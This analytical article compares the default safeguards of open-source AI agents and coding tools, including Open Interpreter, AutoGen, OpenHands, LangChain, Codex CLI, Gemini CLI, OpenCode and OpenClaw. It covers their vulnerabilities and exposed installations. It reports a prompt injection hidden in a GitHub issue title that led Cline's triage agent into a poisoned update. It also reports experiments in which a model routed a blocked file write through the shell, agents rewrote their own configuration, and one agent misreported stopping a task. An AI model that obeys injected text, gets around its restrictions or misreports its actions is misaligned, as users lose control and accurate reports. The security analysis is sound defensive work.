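Adversa AI lists three vulnerabilities in the Python version, none with a CVE number. The most serious for server users is a remote switch for auto-run. Adversa reports that the OpenAI-style endpoint turns off approval, without authentication, when a user's message contains the text AUTO_RUN_ON. The usage guide does not mention this text, but its settings example has the same effect, which supports Adversa's broader point. Adversa is less convincing when it counts the switch against the default configuration, because a fresh install does not start the server.

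Adversa also lists a path traversal flaw in a file-editing function, which it rates 8.1 out of 10 for severity and reports as unpatched in version 0.4.2. The flaw adds little risk on an ordinary install, because approved code could already write wherever the user could. It matters more in products built on Open Interpreter that give outsiders access only to the editing function.

The remaining entry is a code injection flaw in "magic commands", special commands such as `%jupyter`, which exports a conversation. Adversa reports that the flaw allows arbitrary shell commands and an authorization bypass, but does not explain who has to enter the magic command. If it is the person at the keyboard, they could already run shell commands without the flaw.

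Adversa gives Open Interpreter one point out of 15 for its defences, for the approval prompt. The score is a fair description of the defaults, since the project's documentation confirms that the scanner is off and Docker is optional. The assessment does not show that anyone attacked a real user.

### The 2026 rebuild

By 15 June 2026 the project's README described a new version written in Rust, according to a copy in GitPedia's *Openinterpreter*. This version is a fork of Codex, meaning that its developers copied Codex's code and now develop it separately. The README refers people who want the Python version to a fork that volunteers maintain. The Rust and Python programs share a name but have very different protections, and anyone still running the Python package keeps the old defaults.

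The developers now aim the program at low-cost and open models. They had earlier considered alignment a weaker safeguard for some of these kinds of model, so it makes sense that the main protection now comes from the operating system. The new version runs commands in a sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows.

Pozo Ramos, in *Open Interpreter*, updated on 9 November 2026, describes two separate settings. The approval policy determines when the program asks:

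- `untrusted` asks before any command outside a trusted set.
- `on-request` asks when a task needs to go beyond the sandbox.
- `never` does not ask.

The sandbox mode determines what a command can change. In `read-only` it can change nothing, in `workspace-write` it can change files in the project folder, and `danger-full-access` removes the restrictions.

The likely default is `workspace-write` with `on-request`. A walkthrough of the project's documentation on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, shows that pair in a sample configuration under the heading "common settings". A sample is weak evidence for a default, but the pair also matches how Codex normally works. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user marks a folder as trusted, and the fork may have kept that behaviour. Promptfoo's *Open Interpreter* lists `read-only` and `untrusted` under "Safety Defaults", but these are the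 defaults for running the program through Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI systems.

In the Python version, approved code had full use of the user's internet connection. The new Open Interpreter probably also restricts network access more tightly, since OpenAI leaves it off by default in Codex and Promptfoo's settings for the new Open Interpreter include a separate option to turn it on.

The documentation that GitCode summarises also covers extensions. Scripts inside a skill go through the same sandbox and approvals as any other command. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session, are enabled by default, but the user must review each one before it can run, and again if it changes. (System administrators can install hooks that skip this review.)

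Settings stored in a trusted project override the user's own. A downloaded project could therefore loosen the user's approval settings once the user trusts its folder, unless the program restricts which settings a project's files can change.

Promptfoo warns that the sandbox "is not a security boundary for hostile models" and recommends a disposable workspace or an external sandbox for riskier settings. Open Interpreter can also operate a real browser and desktop applications, where a sandbox for local files offers little protection.

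### Deleting a folder under the old and new defaults

Suppose a user working in a project folder asks the agent to free some disk space, and the model generates code to delete a folder of old photographs stored elsewhere on the computer.

The Python version shows the user the deletion command and asks for approval. If the user approves, the command deletes the photographs immediately, because nothing else limits it. With `--auto-run`, the command runs without asking for approval, so the photographs are deleted before the user sees anything.

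In the Rust version with the likely default, the sandbox blocks the deletion because the photographs are outside the project. The agent can then ask to run the command without that restriction, and if the user approves, the photographs are lost as before. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox also covers any program a command starts, so the model cannot get around the limit by putting the deletion in a Python script. AutoGPT's ban on shell commands could be bypassed that way.

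The Python version would ask before deleting a folder inside the project. Codex's design requires no confirmation for work that stays inside the sandbox, so the Rust version would probably delete the folder without asking, unless it has a separate rule for deletion commands. The old default gave more protection to uncommitted work in that folder, provided the user read the prompt.

| Version and settings | Photographs outside the project | Folder inside the project |
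|---|---|---|
| Python, default | Asks, then deletes | Asks, then deletes |
| Python, `--auto-run` | Deletes | Deletes |
| Rust, `workspace-write` and `on-request` | Blocks, then may ask | Probably deletes without asking |
| Rust, `workspace-write` and `never` | Blocks | Probably deletes without asking |
| Rust, `read-only` and `on-request` | Blocks, then may ask | Blocks, then may ask |
| Rust, `--yolo` | Deletes | Deletes |

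The `--yolo` flag removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, and Pozo Ramos considers it suitable only for throwaway environments. It leaves the user about as exposed as `--auto-run` did. Users who only want fewer interruptions can set approvals to `never` and keep the sandbox, which still protects files such as photographs.

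## Developer frameworks and coding agents from 2024

Between AutoGPT and the personal agents of 2026, several open-source projects tried defaults stronger than an approval prompt alone. AutoGen and OpenHands ran code in a container. LangChain would not run model-written Python until the programmer set a flag with "dangerous" in its name. Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's Codex, confined commands with the operating system's sandbox. OpenHands later made its container optional, in 2025, and a redesign of AutoGen left the choice to the programmer.

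AutoGen and LangChain are toolkits, so the people who encounter their defaults are usually developers building software for others. The users of that software get whatever settings the developers chose.

### Containers in AutoGen and OpenHands

AutoGen is Microsoft's framework for programs in which several agents exchange messages. Typically one agent writes code and another runs it, and code execution is on by default. Until January 2024 the code ran wherever AutoGen was running, which was probably their own computer for newcomers.

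AutoGen 0.2.8 made Docker the default for running code. NewReleases' *pypi pyautogen 0.2.8* lists this under breaking changes, meaning existing programs might stop working. AutoGen now started a container, ran the code there and shut the container down, according to Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024). If Docker wasn't running, AutoGen raised an error. Falling back to the host would have been more convenient, but people without Docker would have had no protection and no reason to notice.

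Developers could opt out with one setting or an environment variable. AutoGen also did not create a new container if it was already running in one, so the agent shared a container with the code it ran, as in AutoGPT's Docker installation.

The redesigned AutoGen dropped this default. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent* requires the programmer to supply an executor, the component that decides where code runs, and recommends the Docker one without requiring it. Requiring a choice is better than silently running code on the host by default, but a hurried programmer may well pick whichever executor needs no extra installation. In 2025, version 0.7.2 made Docker the default again for MagenticOne, a ready-made team of agents, and added an optional approval function, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/autogen python-v0.7.2*. Microsoft now encourages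 AutoGen users to move to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, according to a copy of the README on GitHub.

OpenHands is an open-source platform for agents that write software. *OpenHands* (2024) describes running each task session in a separate Docker container, with a folder the user chooses shared into it. The platform's 2025 redesign, V1, relaxed this by running the agent directly on the host unless the developer asks for a sandbox.

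*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons. The old version ran the agent and its tools in separate processes, and if one crashed while the other kept running, the session was corrupted. The container also interfered with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. MCP assumes that an agent can use the credentials, files and editor on the user's machine. The developers had been adding exceptions for local use, and ended up maintaining two versions of the same tools.

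The case for the redesign includes figures from a 15-day period when both versions served users. Failures caused by OpenHands' own software fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations. Most of the failures that disappeared had come from the network link between the agent and the separate place where its tools ran. V1 removed that link by running the two together, which works as well in a container as on a laptop, and OpenHands supplies container images for this. The figures are a good argument for merging the processes, but they have little bearing on whether a fresh install should run directly on the host.

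The MCP argument is stronger, since a coding agent is less useful without access to the user's credentials and editor, but a container protects those same things. The OpenHands developers describe the opt-in sandbox as "preserving flexibility without sacrificing safety". That is true for developers who opt in, but anyone who copies the paper's shortest example gets an agent with their own file permissions.

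OpenHands' command-line tool makes up for some of this with confirmation prompts. According to its documentation, it always asks by default, but the user can choose to approve everything or have a model assess the risk. The toolkit's built-in assessor adds a risk field to each tool call, which the agent's own model apparently fills in, and by default the matching policy stops only for the highest rating. A model that follows an injected instruction could presumably rate the resulting command as harmless.

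OpenHands calls one of its options the "Process sandbox" but warns that it "provides no sandbox isolation", which may confuse newcomers. The documentation advises anyone who is unsure to use Docker.

### LangChain's "dangerous" flag

LangChain is a library for connecting language models to tools and data. Its experimental package includes agents that answer questions about a table, such as average sales by region, by writing Python and running it. These agents would also run code that deletes the user's files if the model wrote it.

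Since version 0.0.61 of that package, released around June 2024, creating one of these agents fails unless the programmer sets `allow_dangerous_code` to true. The error message refers to a security notice, which warns of data loss and says the code needs a sandbox. Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* applied the check to agents for three table libraries and to PALChain, which solves word problems by writing small programs. PALChain already inspected generated code and limited what it could call, but its notice warns that this would not deter a sophisticated attacker. LangChain's reference documentation for the pandas table agent lists the flag as off by default.

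The missing flag has its own CVE record. OSV's *GHSA-wmvm-9vqv-5qpp* (2024) rates earlier versions 7.8 out of 10 for severity because they gave access to Python "without an opt-in step". Those versions had no protection for an attacker to bypass. By that standard, BabyAGI 2o and OpenClaw would each qualify for a CVE record, which is one more reason not to compare projects by CVE count.

LangChain's flag is simple to implement and hard to overlook, but it provides no isolation. Once the programmer sets it, the code runs with the program's full rights and nobody approves individual commands. Only the programmer sees the warning, not the people who later run the application. The developers of Langflow, a visual tool for building this kind of application, had already set the flag for its CSV agent, so the agent could run Python and users could not turn this off. According to OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4*,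 a remote attacker could take over the server by sending the agent a suitable message.

### Sandboxes and graded approvals in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

An early OpenAI help page lists Codex CLI's default mode as "Suggest", in which the program could read files but needed permission to edit them or run commands. By 5 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), the default was "Auto", which let Codex edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking.

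OpenAI's *README / docs refactor* (2025) includes a rule, dated 19 October, that every Codex session starts in a sandbox. Until the user marks a repository as trusted, Codex can only read it and asks before any write or command. Marking the repository as trusted switches Codex to Auto.

Codex therefore asks for approval less often than it did at launch and relies more on its sandbox to limit what the agent can do. Users who read every prompt carefully were probably better protected under "Suggest", at least from damage to the project itself. The sandbox is a clear improvement for users who approve prompts by reflex.

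A prompt injection in a trusted project's files may lead the model to try to upload the user's passwords. According to Sean's *Sandbox & Approval Modes Compared*, a vendor blog post, commands in this mode can read files anywhere on the computer. The command can therefore open the password file, but it cannot send it anywhere because OpenAI's sandbox blocks network access by default. Users lose that protection if they turn on network access, for instance to install packages.

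The Codex sandbox covers local commands. For outside apps and MCP tools, Codex always asks the user before making a call that the tool's developer has labeled as destructive. This safeguard depends on the developer's honesty, since a malicious developer would leave the label off.

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, requires user approval before every tool call in its normal mode, while a middle setting approves file edits automatically. Sean reports that sandboxing is off by default in both, but that switching to YOLO mode, which removes the approval prompts, automatically turns on a Docker sandbox.

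Codex does nearly the opposite, since its "yolo" mode turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. On a fresh install, one careless approval can do more damage in Gemini CLI than in Codex, but when both run without prompts, Gemini CLI is safer, provided the user hasn't shared anything valuable with the container.

### Aider, Goose and OpenCode

Aider, an open-source coding assistant for the terminal, adopted neither a container nor an operating-system sandbox. Wang and colleagues, UCLA researchers who compared 21 agent products in a May 2026 paper, record no sandbox of any kind for Aider and class it as open by default. These findings indicate how far a bad command could reach, but not whether Aider asks before running one.

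The table of default stances leaves out OpenCode and Goose, two other open-source agents, so it doesn't show whether either should be grouped with Aider or with Codex.

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, published advisories in 2026 for several flaws that allowed code execution, including one it fixed in August. It published no advisory for a flaw that the security firm Pillar Security reported on 29 August and made public on 19 October. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains how that flaw worked.

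When a developer signs in to a remote MCP server, the server supplies the web address of the login page. On Windows, and on Linux running inside Windows, OpenCode passed that address to a helper package, which opened the browser by building a PowerShell command around it. The helper did not escape special characters, so a malicious server could put a command in the address, and it would run with the developer's permissions. Such an address could still begin with HTTPS, so checking for that would not have blocked the attack.

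The attack did not involve the model, so requiring approval for the model's commands or sandboxing them would not have stopped it. Only isolating OpenCode as a whole would have limited the attack.

Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8 out of 10, which seems high. Flaws scored that high usually need no action from the victim, but this one required the developer to add the server and then start the sign-in. Still, the server could have been safe when the developer added it and become malicious later under a new owner.

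Anomaly fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, a month after the report, by updating the helper package. The package's maintainers had received a report of the problem in 2023 and fixed it in a later release, but OpenCode was still using an older one. The code change was labelled a refactor, and the release notes did not mention security. Anomaly also declined to request a CVE number, so automatic scanners cannot flag the affected versions (1.0.137 to 1.18.32), and users have to check their version themselves.

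According to Pillar, Anomaly considered a malicious MCP server to be outside its threat model. OpenCode's security policy likewise places servers the user has configured "outside our trust boundary". That is reasonable for an MCP server that runs on the user's own computer, since installing it already means running its code. It is much less convincing for a remote server, because a developer who connects to one expects it to return data and has not agreed to let it run PowerShell. A nearly identical flaw in mcp-remote, another connector, did receive a CVE number in 2025.

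AutoGPT's maintainers also gave security fixes uninformative titles in 2023, but they published advisories within two weeks of the release. Anomaly fixed the problem competently but did not tell users to install the fix.

### Did open defaults cause the incidents?

Some projects stayed permissive, and Wang and colleagues write that such default-open designs are "the source of every public incident in our corpus". If that were well supported, it would be the best available evidence that defaults matter.

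The paper includes 21 "widely used" coding, computer-use and enterprise products, with details taken from documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on a scheme. One then classified the rest, and the other made spot checks. The paper doesn't state its criteria for "widely used" or report how often the two researchers agreed.

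| Stance | Meaning in the comparison | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything allowed until the user restricts it | Aider, Copilot CLI in YOLO mode, Cursor with Auto-Run |
| Partial | Common actions allowed, dangerous ones gated | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Closed | Everything denied until configured | Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI |
| Tiered | Different stances at different layers | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

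The examples fit the definitions loosely. Codex's workspace mode is listed as closed, yet it edits files and runs commands in a trusted folder without asking. Gemini CLI has the same label with no sandbox on by default. (The entry for OpenClaw has its own problem, since the maintainers' documentation contradicts it.)

A bigger problem is that Copilot CLI and Cursor each appear twice. Users have to turn on YOLO mode and Auto-Run, so neither is a default. If someone switches off the prompts in a closed product and loses data, this scheme can count the loss against open defaults. The claim then becomes that incidents happen when agents act without asking, which is plausible but doesn't describe how the software behaved on a fresh install.

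The paper also names only one incident, the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025. It does not list or count the others. Replit is missing from the paper's table of default stances, and the paper gives three different explanations for the deletion: an open default, an over-broad sandbox configuration, and permissions that had accumulated over time. The last two could occur in a product with a closed default.

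Even a full list of incidents would need a comparison with how people use these products. If nine in ten sessions ran without prompts, about nine in ten incidents would happen in those sessions even if prompts prevented nothing. A proper test would compare incidents per session across stances for products that do similar work, but the paper has no usage figures.

Open defaults probably still cause more accidents, because nothing interrupts a bad command, but the comparison adds very little to that argument. Its observation about drift is more useful. In most of the products, permissions can grow during a session, since each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, but they rarely shrink. In the comparison, only Cursor and OpenClaw had any way to narrow them again. A closed default therefore describes an agent's permissions better at the start of use than after many hours.

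### What container experiments showed

Documentation can state that an agent keeps to its workspace without identifying which part of the program enforces this. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested which part does so in Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They started each run in a fresh container with no internet access and judged the result by inspecting the container afterwards, regardless of what the agent had reported.

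The researchers used three kinds of run. In scripted runs, a program replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which showed whether the software would block an action regardless of a model's decisions. In real-model runs, the same model chose the actions for all three agents, and the researchers repeated each test five times. In monitor runs, a script played the agent and the model decided whether its actions could go ahead, as in the automatic review that Claude Code and Codex offer. The researchers tried the default mode, a mode that approves edits, and a bypass (unprompted) mode.

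| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the workspace, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shell command writes to the same place, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Real model contacts an internal host | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Real model prints a secret from another process | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stopping a background task | Reports success, but the process continues | Stops it | No tool for stopping |

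Gemini CLI's file tool appeared to be the strictest, blocking writes outside the workspace even in bypass mode, but the restriction applied only to that tool. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI wrote the forbidden file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked the write. There was no attacker in these runs; the model used the shell to complete its task.

By default, Codex CLI uses a sandbox enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its limits also apply to shell commands. Claude Code asks for approval by default. Codex and Gemini CLI are both classed as "closed", but that label doesn't distinguish Codex's limit on every command from Gemini CLI's limit on one tool.

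Codex reached the internal host in every run, although its default sandbox blocks network access, so these runs were presumably in bypass mode. Claude Code's model never tried to reach the host. When the researchers scripted the attempt, a shell command got through in all three programs, while the built-in web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address first. Claude Code's clean score on the network test therefore reflects its model's behavior, which could change with a different model or an injected instruction. Gemini CLI's masking of the secret also depended on its model, since all three programs left the secret readable.

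Agents can also start sub-agents to handle part of a task. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, so delegating a job did not reduce what a mistake could damage.

Li and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from these results. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent, and they chose tests whose outcomes could not be determined from documentation, so the results are not an overall score for any product. They also ran the programs without the interactive interface, so nobody could answer a prompt. This excluded the main protection in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, whose defaults depend on prompts. Because every program was already inside a container, the tests probably do not show what Gemini CLI's own Docker sandbox would have stopped.

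In bypass mode, all three agents could rewrite their own configuration files. Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that automatically approves only edits, a setting many people would consider mild. The researchers did not check whether the program would then adopt the new settings. If it does, a user who agreed to automatic edits has also let the agent change its own permissions.

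## OpenClaw's first months: exposed installations and remote takeover

Unlike the coding agents of 2024 and 2025, which mostly took instructions from a person at a terminal, OpenClaw takes them from chat apps, so its safety also depends on who can reach it. In January 2026, a standard installation accepted network connections only from its own computer, but owners put tens of thousands of installations on the public internet. Until version 2026.1.29, they could do so without setting a password.

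The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and it became OpenClaw later that week. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security firm Bitsight, quotes Steinberger as saying that the two-month-old weekend project had gained 100,000 stars on GitHub and drawn two million visitors in one week. Steinberger also warned, "Most non-techies should not install this."

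### From a chat message to a shell command

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how a message leads to a command. When the owner asks over Telegram for a backup of a folder, for example, OpenClaw's Telegram adapter checks the sender against an allowlist and passes the message to the gateway, which queues it for the agent. The agent builds a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation, stored notes and any installed skills. If the model replies with a shell command, the gateway forwards it to another process on the owner's machine, which checks the command against a policy and runs it. The agent then reports the result on Telegram.

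All of this traffic passes through the gateway. Anyone who can log in to it can read the owner's chats, send messages in the owner's name and run commands. Unless the owner has turned on the sandbox, those commands have full access to the owner's files.

### What the gateway accepted by default

Security firms disagree about where OpenClaw's gateway listened by default. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, claims it listened on all network connections (0.0.0.0), according to Techzine. Censys, which scans the internet for reachable services, says it listened only locally.

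The project's own records support Censys's account. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists, for version 2026.1.21, an automatic setting that tries the local address first. According to a code change from early February, the gateway uses 0.0.0.0 when the owner selects the LAN (local network) option. On an ordinary install, then, the owner had to change something before a stranger could connect. SecurityScorecard may have generalised from container installations, since OpenClaw's later documentation lists container images as an exception that listens on an exposed address.

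The claim that OpenClaw had no authentication is closer to the truth, at least for the earliest versions. From version 2026.1.10 (the numbers follow the calendar), setup created an access token by default, even for a gateway that accepted only local connections. Owners could still decline the token or set the authentication mode to "none". Version 2026.1.29 removed both options and required a token or password from everyone except people whom Tailscale, a private-network service, had already identified. A release feed from OpenClaw (2026) dates that version to 30 January.

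An installation from December might therefore have had no password, while one from late January had a token unless its owner had opted out. Both ran on the owner's computer and were closed to the internet until someone opened them.

The default for messaging apps was more dangerous. Before version 2026.1.8, a bot could answer anyone if its owner hadn't set an allowlist. According to the changelog, this was especially likely with Telegram bots, which strangers can discover. An attacker didn't need network access to the gateway, because Telegram would deliver the message. Version 2026.1.8 introduced the pairing code for unknown senders, and users were told to update as soon as possible. That version came out almost three weeks before the late-January surge, so most owners probably never had the open version.

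### How local installations ended up on the internet

During setup, the owner chooses whether OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections from the same computer, from all networks, or through Tailscale. The first option alone doesn't let an owner reach an agent on a rented server from a phone. Censys notes that the documentation recommended an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection to the server, but Cruz found that many people chose an easier method.

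Some users selected the LAN option on a rented server, where it exposes the gateway to the whole internet. Since version 2026.1.21, the control page had refused unencrypted connections from other computers because the browser could not identify the connecting device. But the error message named a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that lifted this restriction. With that setting on, the token was the only barrier, and OpenClaw set no minimum length for it. Cruz used the single letter "a". Keeping the generated token was much safer than choosing a memorable one.

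Other owners used a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to a service on the same machine. Every visitor's request then reached the gateway as a local connection. According to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, OpenClaw accepted local connections without a login, so a stranger who found the proxy got full control.

It is less clear whether a token would have stopped this. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* describes the flaw as a way around the login. But according to the changelog, version 2026.1.24-3 hardened the handling of "unauthenticated proxied connects", which suggests that the fully open gateways had no authentication configured. Version 2026.1.29 went further and treated a local connection as remote if the request was addressed to a different host name, unless the request carried headers from a proxy the owner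 had marked as trusted.

OpenClaw's default of listening only for local connections was sound, but OpenClaw undermined it by trusting those connections. A reverse proxy is a standard way to publish a web service, and one running on the same machine passes remote requests to the service as local connections. The developers could have predicted that owners would mistakenly expose OpenClaw this way.

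### CVE-2026-25253

An attacker could also take over an installation that its owner had never exposed. The security firm depthfirst found that a single visit to a malicious web page was enough, as depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains. (RCE stands for remote code execution.)

Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in the browser. This page could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. It saved the address without the owner's confirmation, connected to it immediately and sent the owner's access token. An attacker could put their own server's address in the link and collect the token from anyone who clicked it.

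If a gateway accepts only local connections, an attacker with a stolen token must connect from the same computer. A script on the attacker's page could do this through the victim's browser. Browsers restrict what one website can do to another, but for WebSockets, a kind of two-way connection, they rely on the server to reject requests from unfamiliar sites. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check which site a request came from, so the script could log in with the stolen token.

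The token gave administrator rights, including control of the safety settings that limited what the model could do. The attacker could turn off command approvals, which depthfirst says OpenClaw still used by default for dangerous commands, and move execution from the container to the host. Enabling the sandbox therefore gave owners no extra protection against an attacker who had the token.

The patch makes the control page show a confirmation prompt before it connects to a new gateway address. Such prompts work better here than for shell commands because owners rarely change gateways, so an unexpected prompt should stand out.

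The sources disagree on which versions were affected. depthfirst lists everything up to 2026.1.24-1, while GitHub's advisory, *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), lists everything up to 2026.1.28 and names 2026.1.29 as the fix. The advisory's range is safer to rely on. According to the changelog, version 2026.1.20 was the first to let the control page read a gateway address from a link, as a convenience for people with remote gateways. If this change introduced the flaw, the flaw existed for about ten days, though most people were installing the program during that time.

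The change list for 2026.1.29 doesn't mention the new confirmation step, much as AutoGPT's and OpenCode's release notes obscured their security fixes. OpenClaw's maintainers did publish an advisory promptly (depthfirst's 1 February account already links to it), whereas AutoGPT users had waited eleven days for one.

### Six counts of exposed instances

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from about 21,000 to 250,000. They were made on different dates and with different methods, so the larger counts don't reflect growth alone.

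On 31 January, Censys found 21,639 instances by searching for the titles of the Clawdbot and Moltbot control pages. Less than a week earlier, it had counted about 1,000. The search did not include a title with the name OpenClaw, so it probably missed the newest installations. Bitsight scanned the default port every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct instances, some of which had probably gone offline before the scans ended.

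In its 9 February report, SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 instances, then searched for the small icon that browsers show in a tab and found 40,214. Of these, 23,505 had an active control panel, according to Techzine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* adds that the 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, so the number of separate servers was probably well below 40,000.

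The figure of 135,000 also comes from SecurityScorecard. Its report, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, points to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes, and the firm's running total had passed 135,000 around when the report appeared. The actual number of installations is unlikely to have tripled so quickly. A broader search, or a running total that still counted instances that had gone offline, could explain much of the difference.

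Censys' data showed 63,070 instances that answered a probe on 31 March. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes this as a sharp fall from the February peak and credits public warnings. That may be right, but if the peak is SecurityScorecard's 135,000, the two counts come from different scanners. Censys' own figure had roughly tripled since January, but Censys had changed its method in that time, so neither comparison is good evidence of a trend.

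A figure of about 245,000 also circulates, but its origin is unclear. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes the nearest match, a public watchboard with 250,586 entries. The watchboard records whether each instance is active, so its total may include many that are no longer running.

| Count | Scanner | Date in 2026 | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys | 31 January | Control pages with the two older titles |
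| Over 30,000 | Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct instances on the default port over 13 days |
| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | By 9 February | Instances matched by icon |
| Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | About 9 February | Running total |
| 63,070 | Censys, via CyberDesserts | 31 March | Instances that answered that day |
| 250,586 | Public watchboard | Not given | Entries in a list, with a field for activity |

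The Censys figures are the most useful for estimating how many people were at risk on a given day, because each describes a single day. Even these figures include some well-protected gateways, since Censys found that most of the instances still required a token.

### Exposure and compromise

A smaller number of gateways were open to anyone. In late January, a researcher using the search engine Shodan found nearly a thousand installations with no authentication, according to Kaspersky. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly got into some exposed systems and could read API keys and months of private chats, send messages as the owner, and run commands with administrator rights. Krebs on Security (2026) reports his warning that such access also lets an attacker filter or alter what the owner sees. O'Reilly's work shows that real installations could be taken over, but he reported no harm.

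Attackers were also looking for exposed installations. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy gateway and recorded the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while others ignored the model and tried to bypass authentication and run commands directly. Because these attempts targeted a decoy, they are little evidence of how often attackers succeeded elsewhere.

SecurityScorecard's risk figures are harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that the firm flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63 percent of deployments were vulnerable, which would be about 25,000 of the 40,214. The two figures must therefore use different definitions, and neither counts victims. If the flagged flaws include CVE-2026-25253, an external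 scan is also a poor measure of it, because the attack required a click from the owner and worked equally well on installations that scanners could not see.

The firm also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but those breaches need not have involved OpenClaw. Many instances ran on cloud servers, whose addresses pass from one customer to the next, and a server with one badly configured service often has others. Infosecurity Magazine therefore goes too far in presenting the link as a sign that attackers were already gaining access.

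In one incident from this period, an attacker installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers through Cline, an AI coding assistant. On 28 January the attacker opened an issue on Cline's GitHub page and hid an instruction in its title. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming issues and let any GitHub user trigger it. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which then installed OpenClaw with full system access. The victims had never chosen to run OpenClaw, so safer defaults in its setup procedure would not necessarily have helped them.

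### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, in three waves: 73 by 16 February, 150 more by the end of February, and 247 after that. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted the advisories by the part of the system where each flaw occurred, and compared the full set with a February snapshot of 190.

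| Part of the system | February snapshot | By 15 April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messages from chat apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

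The gateway had more flaws than any other component, and also the most serious ones, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. This fits its role, since it connects all the others.

The chat-app flaws are the clearest case of one mistake repeated across the code. In the February snapshot, 13 advisories concerned allowlists that accepted a name the sender could change. For example, the owner of a Nextcloud Talk account might allow messages from a particular user named "alice". Anyone else on that server could then change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The Telegram adapter accepted usernames, which someone else can claim after the original user gives them up.

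These were deliberate choices. OpenClaw's test suite included a check that Telegram usernames worked in an allowlist. The fix mostly deleted code, and it reversed the test to check that usernames don't work. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13, because each adapter's developer had separately decided which field to trust. Their argument is persuasive, although a flaw in shared code would have affected every app at once.

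Severity ratings can also understate the risk when flaws combine. The researchers describe three advisories for flaws in the gateway and the process that runs commands, none rated above high. An attacker who chains these flaws can go from a tool call by the model to running code on the host without authenticating.

Only some of the 470 advisories applied to a typical installation. The Nextcloud Talk flaw didn't affect owners who used only WhatsApp, and the container flaws affected only people who had turned on the sandbox. The analysis doesn't include the number of advisories that applied to a fresh install, which would be the most useful figure for judging the defaults.

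The 11 advisories on the model's context are also a poor measure of the danger of prompt injection, because OpenClaw's maintainers don't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. Most of the 470 advisories probably had no CVE number, since Pirch and colleagues found only about 100 CVE entries for OpenClaw by May. Tools that rely only on CVE numbers would miss the advisories without one.

### Warnings and early fixes

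The US standards agency NIST published *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a catalogue entry for the link flaw, on 1 February. Security teams use such entries to identify flaws, but people running an agent at home seldom see them. Institutions also warned their own members. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains the attack, names 2026.1.29 as the patched version, and advises turning off automatic downloads from npm, the registry that distributes OpenClaw, so that people can review packages before installing them. This precaution would have helped against a poisoned update like Cline's, but would also delay an urgent patch.

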